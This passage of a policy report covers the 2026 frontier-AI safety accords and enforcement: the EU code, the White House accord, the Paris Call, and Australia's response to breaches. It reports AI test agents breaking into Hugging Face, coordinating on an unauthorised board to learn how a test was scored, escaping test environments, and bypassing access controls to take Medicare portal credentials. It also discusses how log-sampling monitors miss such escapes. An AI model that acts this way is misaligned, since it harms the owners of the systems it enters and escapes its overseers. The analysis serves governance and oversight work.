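California and New York rely mainly on publication and on holding companies to what they publish. The European code specifies more of what a framework must contain, including the dangers it must cover, and the Commission can take a model off the market. But most of the leading developers are headquartered in California, so its attorney general can reach them more easily than the Commission can.

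### Burden, reach and speed

Companies and their lawyers complain that the code demands too much. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, calls the code's obligations extensive and warns that its rules for compliance and audits may conflict with companies' existing processes. The firm also finds that the code leaves some questions unanswered, such as the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A company could therefore spend a lot on compliance without being sure that it complies.

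The safety chapter applies to only a few companies, though, and most of them had already promised to test their models, set thresholds and protect their weights. For a company with billions in revenue, writing a model report costs little compared with training the model. The complaint is more convincing for a smaller developer whose model took just over 10^25 operations to train. It has to produce much the same paperwork with far fewer staff, and may have no reason to think its model is dangerous. A higher computing threshold would help, as long as the Commission still designated smaller models with dangerous abilities.

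President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings to increase the tension. But the Act also applies to Mistral and to Chinese companies, and governments normally regulate products sold in their territory. Some effects outside Europe are still likely, because a company that builds a safeguard for one market may find it easier to use it everywhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought in 2025 that the safety chapter could shape expectations worldwide.

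The EU also has less power over AI developers than the critics suggest. It took months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, following American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

Others complain that enforcement is too slow and timid. In November, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter to EU leaders, together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

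There are limits to how fast the Commission can act. It had held its powers for less than a month when it sent the first letters, and a hasty decision might not survive in court. Asking questions before imposing penalties is also fair to the companies. But these reasons for caution do not address verification. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and by October the Office had only about 125 employees. Its staff have to check model reports from some of the richest companies in the world, and Benifei thinks there are nowhere near enough of them.

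## The White House accord and the Paris Call of 2026: new promises after real incidents

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, whose website is the main place where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

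METR investigated separately and reported on 26 August. The roughly 1,200 agents running were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

Anthropic and Google had also disclosed that models under test had entered other organisations' systems, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that a Meta model had reached beyond its test environment. The Seoul commitments of 2024 covered risks before release but contained no specific promise to keep a model under test out of other people's computers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that a New York Times investigation found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety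 warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator could notice strange messages between agents while a test is still running, whereas an auditor who arrives months later has to rely on what was logged.

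### The White House accord

President Trump, who wanted to stay ahead of China, had turned down calls for new regulation but backed outside audits and stronger internal controls as long as they were voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. On 29 September, he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred term for AI. The accord brought in no new developer, since all six companies had already signed in Seoul. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

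The accord takes up one page. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and that ensure the models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work;
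4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The promise about hacking is the most concrete part because it commits the companies to a result. Most commitments on frontier AI describe a process, such as testing or assessing, which a company can claim to have followed however badly it went. Under this promise, if a model breaks into a hospital's network during a test, the company has broken its commitment, and the hospital may well be able to prove it from its own records. The word "unintended" leaves some room for argument, since an agent that a customer has told to search for security flaws may go further than the customer meant, though the incidents of 2026 were not borderline cases.

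The third layer is weaker than it sounds. The outside assessor will examine whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer's staff review the logs of one agent in twenty, chosen at random. If ten agents in a large test start probing outside systems, the review has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. An auditor who confirmed the sampling rate could still report that the control was operating as intended. To judge whether the control was good enough, the auditor would need a separate standard, such as a maximum acceptable chance of missing an escape. The accord contains no such standard and no common testing method, so two auditors could judge the same controls differently.

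The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and none of the four layers provides for sending it to the public or the government. Reporting to the committee could still be useful, because directors who do not run the company day to day would hear about a failed control from someone other than the managers responsible for it. It would also strengthen governance, which SaferAI had found weak at most companies. But if the committee hears of a serious problem and accepts the managers' reasons for going ahead, the company does not have to tell anyone outside.

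The accord also omits the central promise of the Seoul commitments, which is to hold back a model whose risks the company cannot control. It lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as subjects to monitor, but sets no level of ability at which a company must add safeguards. A developer could carefully monitor a model's growing skill at designing pathogens, report it to the board and still release the model without breaking the accord.

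Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself, because the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Basu notes that the text leaves open the possibility of tougher federal rules. The companies wrote that it may make sense to turn the measures into law as the technology develops, and that they would carry them out whether or not the law required it.

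### From signature to deadlines

Trump then set up a task force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, which first met on 15 October. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on carrying out the accord. Emil Michael of the Defense Department leads a reporting committee that is to develop ways for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. This would fill a gap, since the accord's four layers do not require a company to tell anyone outside it about an incident.

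On 3 December, officials met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX in xAI's place, and the White House announced the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- by 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an outside auditor and announces a process for introducing the internal controls;
- by 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

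These dates make the accord much easier to check. On 1 January a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the order is odd, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they could use to judge the controls. The companies may have wanted their auditors to help write the standards, but that would make the auditors less independent when applying them.

It is also unclear how firm the deadlines are. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse cites Semafor in describing them as binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The White House's wording is softer, at least for the board committee. Clayton has said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing involving AI. Breaking a voluntary accord is not in itself illegal, but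 the Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it might have a case against a company that announced an audit and never commissioned one.

The task force may end too soon to follow up. The White House set it up for 120 days. If these run from the first meeting, they end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline. By then, the companies will have had time to appoint people and write documents, but barely enough time to show whether the controls work.

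The American government has another way of checking, which the accord does not use. In a June 2026 executive order, Trump asked developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A classified benchmark that the National Security Agency and other bodies were told to develop determines which models qualify. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that did not submit a model should have.

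Government testers have access to classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a private auditor lacks, but the government may be in conflict with the company it is testing. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that agencies could use the arrangement against companies that had fallen out with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. A private auditor avoids this problem but depends on the company for its fee. Letting the company choose from a government-approved list of auditors would reduce both problems, but the accord does not provide for this.

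Congress could turn the four layers into law. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the task force for strong security standards for autonomous agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates have since published ideas about regulation, and Gates's include a separate AI regulator. Democrats will lead the next Congress. The accord might help a bill pass, because six companies have already promised to hire auditors and would find it hard to argue that doing so is impossible.

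### The Paris Call: who came and who signed

France took a different approach on 9 November. President Macron brought together about 50 people, some in Paris and some by video, and the meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Several of the most important governments took part without signing:

| | Took part in the meeting | Signed the Call |
|---|---|---|
| France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | yes | yes |
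| Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone | yes | no |
| United States | yes, through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | no |
| China | not on the published list | no |

Ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. ABC Color reports that executives of only seven companies attended, so at least three companies signed without an executive present. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that Google and Meta did not sign. NVIDIA and xAI did not sign either. Four non-governmental organisations also signed: Bengio's research organisation LawZero; SaferAI, which had graded the companies' frameworks; AI Safety Connect; and the French think tank Ifri. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) takes this list from the office of the Canadian prime minister,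 which said others could still join.

Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities, but four of the governments represented at the meeting had not signed. Britain is the most surprising of the four, because it hosted the first summit and its AI Security Institute coordinates the international network whose work the Call relies on. Prime Minister Andy Burnham took part remotely and offered the institute's expertise. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026). Neither position explains why the two countries did not sign, though Takaichi's suggests that Japan may prefer technical cooperation to a common framework.

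The Paris Call was new because several governments and the companies signed the same text, with separate tasks for each. The French presidency presented it as the first declaration to combine companies' commitments with a coordinated international response, but the Seoul commitments arguably did that earlier.

### What the signatories promised

The first group of promises concerns evaluation. Governments, developers and researchers will use the existing network of institutes to set up a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. They will publish the results, except for sensitive ones, in standard formats and collect them in a public repository.

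Such a repository could be very useful, because anyone who wants to compare two models today has to search through long reports in which each developer describes its own tests. But the institutes' joint exercises showed that scores can differ widely when testers use different instructions, so a standard format helps only if the testing procedure is standard too. The exception for sensitive results is also likely to remove the most important ones, which might leave mostly ordinary failures in the repository. A detailed account of how well a model helps with a biological weapon might assist an attacker, and developers have commercial reasons to call other results sensitive. The signatories could partly address this by publishing the subject and date of every test whose results they withhold, and who carried it out.

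In the second group of commitments, the signatories promise to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control, and to study whether to create a special international mechanism for this. In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew about the attack before the developer knew that its agents were behind it. A system in which only developers send alerts would have produced no alert until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. An effective system would also have to accept reports from attacked organisations and pass them quickly to every developer that might be responsible.

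Governments also plan secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These channels should bring in warnings like those that OpenAI's executives reportedly brushed aside. However, many of the people with such information work in the United States, whose government did not sign, and a confidential channel in Paris or Ottawa does not protect an employee in San Francisco from dismissal.

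In a third group of promises, developers said they will publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, enable qualified independent experts to evaluate the models, strengthen internal oversight, and create mechanisms to interrupt the models' operation.

The last of these, in effect a promise of an off switch, means different things for different signatories. OpenAI can stop a model that runs on its own servers, provided that it notices the problem. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot stop the copies on other people's computers. Mistral and Black Forest Labs have released models this way, and Hugging Face's business is built around sharing them. For such companies, the promise can cover only the versions they host themselves, unless they decide before release that a model is too dangerous to publish. The Élysée's summary does not address this difference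 or specify how quickly a shutdown must work or who may order it, so a developer could keep the promise with a procedure that takes three days and requires five people to sign off.

Finally, policymakers promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. They want to protect the people affected and give companies legal certainty. Clear rules on which court should hear a case would serve both aims. The aims may conflict over how much a company must pay, because a cap on damages would give companies more certainty but leave some victims without full compensation.

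### Does the Call lack teeth?

CeSIA, the French safety group that also signed the open letter on EU enforcement that month, says the Call lacks teeth. That description is hard to dispute, because the Call contains no shared risk limits and the Élysée's communiqué, as Libnanews observes, gives no timetable or sanctions. The Call's supporters can answer that international cooperation has to begin somewhere and that the signatories accepted more specific tasks than governments did at Bletchley. The Call starts from the premise that neither states nor companies can manage the risks alone. Its signatories also want a clear and predictable regulatory framework, which suggests that they do not see the Call as a substitute for law.

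The Call's missing timetable is a more serious weakness than its missing sanctions, because without dates nobody can show that a signatory is late. The Seoul commitments had no sanctions either, but their deadline seems to have prompted several companies to publish frameworks. The Call's signatories could set dates now without negotiating any penalty, for example by promising a first version of the repository by mid-2027.

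### The accord and the Call beside the promises of 2024

| Question | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Six named companies, and within each an internal team and a board committee | Ten companies and six governments, with different tasks; no particular posts |
| What triggers the duty? | Training and using frontier models; the first deadlines are 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | A serious incident triggers the alerts; no dates for the rest |
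| What must they do? | Monitor models, keep them out of other systems, audit the controls and fix problems | Evaluate models in a common way, publish results, report incidents and be able to interrupt models |
| Who checks? | An outside auditor whom the company hires | Qualified independent experts, with some results open to the public |
| What follows if they do not? | No stated consequence | No stated consequence; governments will clarify liability for harm |

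The accord adds most to the Seoul commitments on the first and fourth questions. In Seoul, companies promised to explain how outsiders would be involved, "if at all". The accord requires each of the six companies to have an outside auditor. This may change little for companies that had signed the European code of practice, since the code already requires independent evaluation in most cases. It matters more for Meta, which refused to sign the code. However, outsiders test how dangerous the model is under the European code, while under the accord they may test only whether the company's controls work as designed.

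The Call adds public results, incident alerts, whistleblower channels and shutdown mechanisms, and it also assigns tasks to governments. These measures are mostly useful after something has gone wrong, or when outsiders want to find out whether something might. The accord concentrates on preventing failures inside the company. A developer that took both seriously would have an auditor to test its containment, a mechanism to shut down any agents that escaped, and a contact to alert about the escape.

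Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed both the accord and the Call. Of the 20 companies that signed in Seoul, nine have signed at least one of the two. The other eleven include Amazon and all three Chinese signatories. Five of the Call's ten companies are new to such commitments, but some, such as the video company Synthesia, are not known for models that could help someone make a weapon.

Neither the four layers nor the commitments that the Élysée described include a level of risk at which development must stop, so both texts fall short of what companies promised in 2024. The signatories of the Seoul commitments have not formally withdrawn that promise, but several have weakened it in their own frameworks, and the two new texts do not restore it. This is a strange response to a year in which models repeatedly got out of their test environments. Companies have agreed to more checks on whether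 their safeguards work, but have made fewer promises about what they will do if the safeguards are not good enough.

### King Charles's principles and Britain's plans for the G20

A third text, the Dumfries House Principles, followed on 4 December. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that organises conferences, then led the confidential discussions that produced the principles. LaCasse reports that companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI support them. The ten principles include that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", that people should always remain in control of it, and that its benefits and burdens should be fairly shared. Another is that prudence at the frontier is common sense, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles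 for human-centred AI* (2026).

The principles answer almost none of the five questions, and their drafters did not intend them to. The foundation says they do not prescribe a regulatory system. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, valued them because they go beyond regulation to questions about values. In IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, says that engineers now have to put the principles into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring systems as they change, and making sure that people can intervene. This is a fair summary of the work the principles leave undone. Their publication may make it a little harder for the companies to argue against human control later, but "prudence" is so vague that a company could ignore it and still claim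 to have followed it.

The British government has a more ambitious plan, a global agreement on AI. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which it could escape human control. He wants G20 leaders to ratify the agreement at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI thinks Britain can bring people together partly because it is not competing with the United States and China for the lead.

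A G20 agreement would include the United States and China, whose absence is the largest gap in the Paris Call. Of the six countries that signed in Paris, only France and Canada are G20 members in their own right. But the G20 normally works by consensus, so any member can insist on weaker wording, and Trump opposes new rules even at home. Britain faced the same choice between broad membership and strong commitments at Bletchley. It got China and the United States to sign, but the declaration set no specific duty for any company.

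Burnham has so far said that people must stay in control, but not what measures would ensure it. A narrow agreement would have a better chance than a broad one. Governments that cannot agree on how much risk to accept might still agree that a developer whose model breaks into a foreign company's systems must tell that company within a fixed number of days. They all have companies that could be the next victim, and the rule would not require shared risk thresholds or access to anyone's models.

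## Why enforcement is hard across borders

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching Australia's spending on medicines when it ran into access restrictions on a government website. It tried other ways in and reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Edison, 2026) reports that the model retrieved source code, credentials and aggregate health statistics, and wrote files to the system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patient records.

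Nobody in Australia seems to have noticed the breach. OpenAI found out in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. It had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

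### What Australia could compel

OpenAI admitted the facts of the breach, but Australia could compel very little. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to report such a breach (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Sam Altman declined to appear at the hearing, and an Australian committee has no practical way to make someone in San Francisco attend.

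Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Australia's Criminal Code already makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence, even if the offender is abroad and only the result occurs in Australia. But a prosecutor must show that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says nobody intended the access, and a court cannot convict the model itself.

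By November the government had largely given up on penalties in this case. Albanese called the breach minor, and HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that OpenAI will probably face no consequences. On 10 November he accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review and promised a bill for 2027. Companies would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (actions that a system's users did not intend) within a fixed period. A new regulator would oversee security controls, evaluate models and impose penalties. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable precautions.

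Such an offence would suit AI agents better than the existing one, because a prosecutor could rely on poor precautions without proving intent. Edison points out that the government has yet to define how much a company must have known or how negligent it must have been. It would also help to define the precautions. If the law required developers to cut test environments off from the internet and monitor every exception, a court could decide fairly easily whether a company had done so. If the law required only "reasonable" precautions, the two sides would spend years arguing about industry practice.

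### A developer on another continent

Australia would have to enforce even a well-written law against a company whose headquarters, engineers and records are mostly in California. The usual solution is to regulate whatever the company sells locally, as the European Union does. The model that entered the Medicare portal was not on sale anywhere, so a rule about products on the Australian market would not have covered it.

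A government can get around the problem of jurisdiction by placing the duty on the company instead of the model. Australia, for example, could require any developer that sells AI services there to meet Australian rules on containment and reporting for all its models, including those it is still testing abroad. A developer that refused could lose the right to sell there. This is probably the best answer, but its effectiveness depends on the size of the market. A company might leave a small country rather than open its laboratory to that country's inspectors. Several countries with the same rule would have much more influence than any of them alone.

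Investigators also need evidence, and OpenAI's own review is the main source for what its model did and why. If the company refused to provide the underlying records, Australian police would probably need American help to get them. A law can make this easier by requiring companies to keep logs for a fixed period and hand them over as a condition of doing business.

### What outsiders can't see

Customers and researchers can test a filter once a product is on sale, but they cannot see whether the company isolates its models during training or whether anyone reads the alerts. The owner of the Medicare portal and the developer of the model both missed the breach for at least six weeks.

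OpenAI has since reacted faster. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet improperly. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. A reporting deadline of a few days therefore looks feasible, at least for a large developer that monitors its agents.

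However, a reporting duty covers only what a company finds, and searching is expensive. To look for past incidents, OpenAI was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data with about 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A small developer could not afford this. Designing the logs and alarms before the tests begin would be much cheaper, and a regulator could require every developer to do so.

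Companies also want to keep their training methods secret, and governments want to protect what they know about weapons and security flaws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for dividing the testing of models between private auditors and public bodies. Private auditors would run the less sensitive tests, which they can do by using a model as a customer would. Public bodies with security clearances would run the tests that require access to the model's inner workings.

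This division works well within one country. Across borders, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so other governments would have to accept its results. Australia, for example, would depend on American testers to tell it whether an American model was safe.

Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for not telling victims. An organisation whose system an agent has entered needs to know when it happened, which files the agent opened and what it changed. None of this reveals how the developer trained the model. OpenAI gave a different reason for its delay. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to report even partial information.

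### Competition, non-signatories and open models

A company that takes expensive precautions may fall behind one that does not. Anthropic made this argument when it dropped its general pledge to pause. Governments similarly worry about losing investment. In *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, listed "regulatory flight" among the possible downsides of enforcement.

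The best response is to limit careless developers' access to large markets. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries whose rules meet common standards. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. A careless developer would then lose customers instead of gaining them. In support of using trade, Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found older treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. The scheme depends on the largest markets joining early, because a small group of certified countries would mostly hurt itself by restricting trade.

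Non-signatories are mainly a problem for voluntary accords, since a law such as the AI Act binds them anyway. Rules are harder to enforce on openly released models because anyone can copy the weights and the developer may be in a country that refuses to cooperate. Australia's plan includes mandatory evaluation of open models, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Australia might apply this requirement to websites and cloud companies that offer such models there, but it cannot stop a foreign company from publishing one.

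Running a very large model for many users takes a lot of computing power, which is usually rented. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have therefore proposed that cloud companies check the identities and intentions of their biggest customers, much as banks do, and report those who match a high-risk profile. This would hinder a criminal group that needed thousands of processors, but not someone running a smaller model on their own machine. For open models, the evaluation before release therefore matters more than any later check.

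### When the home government decides

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a state can act against a developer on its own territory. It issued a directive to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. The company did not think the potential security issue behind the order justified it, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. The European Commission, by comparison, has only mentioned the possibility of a recall.

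The directive shows that enforcement against a leading developer is possible, but it did little for safety in other countries. It restricted who could use the models and gave foreign regulators no say in how Anthropic built or tested them. It also weakens those regulators' main threat, which is to order a company to take its model off the European market, because Washington may remove the model first. Such a removal would also prevent European institutes from getting the model to examine it.

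President Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He asked the United States to share the technology with other democracies and said that France would also invest more in its own AI industry. Building up that industry would take years. A quicker remedy would be for governments to agree that foreign safety institutes can keep testing a model when its home government restricts foreign access to it. That government could still keep the model from foreign customers, while its allies could still judge the danger.

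### When does breaking a rule pay?

Suppose that a regulator does have jurisdiction. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

G < p × F,

where G is what it gains from breaking the rule, p is the chance that the regulator catches it, and F is the penalty.

A company with a turnover of $40 billion might earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model before the required safeguards are ready. The maximum European penalty for a company of that size is $1.2 billion, so even if the regulator were certain to catch it, the company would still come out $800 million ahead. If the chance of being caught were one in two, the expected penalty would be $600 million and the expected net gain $1.4 billion. Better detection alone cannot remove the incentive to release early, because the penalty is smaller than the gain.

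Now add the loss of market access. Suppose that the regulator also takes the model off the market, which costs the company $3 billion in profit. The total penalty rises to $4.2 billion, and obeying the rule pays as long as

p > 2 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 0.48.

The regulator must therefore catch about half of all breaches. It must also be willing to use the power. If the company thinks that a regulator would remove the model in only one case out of five, the expected penalty after detection is

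$1.2 billion + 0.2 × $3 billion = $1.8 billion,

and breaking the rule pays again, even if detection is certain. The Commission's reluctance to go beyond information requests may be fair to the companies, but if it lasts, they will adjust their estimates.

A country whose market is worth $100 million to the company can add very little to this sum. Thirty such countries acting together could match the $3 billion.

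The formula leaves out reputation, the consciences of staff and the possibility that a company in a race values being first at far more than $2 billion. It also assumes that somebody chose to break the rule, but OpenAI did not choose to enter the Medicare portal. In cases like this, the gain is the money and time a company saves by monitoring its tests less closely, and the penalty has to make that saving unattractive.

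Companies can also have a financial reason to hide a breach. Suppose a breach has only a 5% chance of coming out if the company says nothing, and the penalty for concealment is $100 million. Silence then has an expected cost of $5 million, so it is cheaper than reporting if a reported breach would bring a $20 million fine. Australia plans to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties, which would make reporting less expensive. Whistleblowers can also help by making discovery more likely. If they raise the chance to 30%, the expected cost of silence rises to $30 million, and the company does better to report and take the fine.

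### What inspectors could check

Many proposals for international enforcement focus on computing power, because large numbers of advanced chips are easier to find and count than software. Scholefield and colleagues rank the main verification methods by feasibility. The most feasible is tracking chips through customs and financial records. Remote sensing is next, with satellites and infrared images revealing data centres and electricity use indicating how heavily they are being used. On-site inspections are harder to arrange. Built-in hardware checks, such as chips that report their location or detect when they are linked into an unauthorised cluster, need more research and might require companies to replace or modify existing chips.

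How useful these methods are depends on where governments set the threshold. The review lists four suggestions for the amount of training computation at which international rules would begin. They come from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil; Tolga Bilge; Trager and colleagues; and the campaign group PauseAI. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. In 29 days it completes about 10^21 operations. The table shows what a developer would need to reach each threshold in that time.

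| Proposal | Threshold (operations) | Chips needed for 29 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | 1 | 1.4 kW |
| Bilge | 10^23 | 100 | 140 kW |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | 1,000 | 1.4 MW |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | 10,000 | 14 MW |

Satellites cannot find a single chip that draws about as much power as a hair dryer, so enforcement at the lowest threshold would depend almost entirely on chip sales records and on cloud companies. A run of 10^26 operations in the same time would need 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts, which is much harder to hide. But a high threshold misses smaller models that better algorithms have made dangerous, so governments would have to lower it as algorithms improve. Heim and Leonie Koessler suggested revising it every couple of months.

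Satellite images and electricity bills don't show what a data centre is computing. Ten thousand chips might be used to train one large model or to answer millions of customers' questions. Cloud companies could report how much computing each customer uses, but a developer that owns its data centre could lie about its use, so inspectors would eventually have to go inside.

Inspectors on site could carry out most of an ordinary safety audit. They could count the chips, compare training logs with what the company had declared, and check who had access to the model's weights. They could also try to reach the internet from a test environment that should be isolated. The International Atomic Energy Agency reviews documents and interviews staff at nuclear facilities to find out whether they take safety seriously, and AI inspectors could do the same. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections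 when one member suspects another of violating it.

Inspectors still could not certify that a model is safe. Britain's AI institute has said that its own evaluations cannot do this. A model that does well on a test of a dangerous ability is not necessarily dangerous either, as the researcher Luca Righetti has pointed out. Anthropic found much the same with its biology tests. Inspectors also cannot count copies of stolen weights or know what engineers will add to a model after the visit.

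Counting chips would not have revealed the Medicare breach, since the amount of computing was irrelevant. Inspecting the test environment might have prevented it, if the inspectors had found the open route to the internet. After the breach, inspectors would have had to find a few relevant files among the petabytes of data that OpenAI needed thousands of processors to search.

### The proposal for a conditional treaty

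Scholefield and colleagues combine several of these methods in a proposed treaty. Governments would agree on a computing threshold, which their AI safety institutes would set and revise. A developer could continue above it only on certain conditions:

- public testers examine the model during development, with access to its inner workings, and are convinced that its risks are acceptable;
- accredited auditors check the developer's security and its management of risk;
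- cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computing they use;
- inspectors and records of chip sales confirm that nobody is training a large model in secret.

If the institutes found a risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to pause the model's development. Ideally, the treaty would cover both military and civilian models. The United States and China would both have to join for it to work.

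The proposal would fill several gaps in the Seoul commitments, because the developer would no longer judge its own remaining risk and a government would have to act on the result. It does not specify the computing threshold or how much risk is unacceptable. Institutes from different countries would have to agree on both, but their network has so far published no risk thresholds.

The most common objection is that governments won't agree to such a treaty soon. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, and separately Huw Roberts and colleagues, pointed to rivalry between states, the different approaches of Washington, Beijing and Brussels, and how slowly treaties are negotiated and ratified. They would first strengthen existing bodies and voluntary agreements. The nuclear precedent supports their caution, because a UN conference approved the atomic agency's statute in 1956 but the treaty that widened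 its mandate came 12 years later. In November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

More fundamentally, the treaty moves the problem of enforcement from companies to governments. If the institutes found a risk unacceptable, the American government could still let the company continue. The proposal makes states responsible for imposing the pause but sets no penalty for a state that refuses. Trade restrictions could provide one, though few countries could afford to use them against the United States or China. The military part would be harder still to enforce, because each government would have to give outsiders some access to the models it most wants to hide.

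José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas prefer a framework convention, in which governments accept general duties first and add detailed protocols later, as they did on climate change. Such a convention is easier to sign, but the protocols may never follow. Villalobos and Maas would reduce that risk by listing the planned protocols in the original text, with dates for negotiating them.

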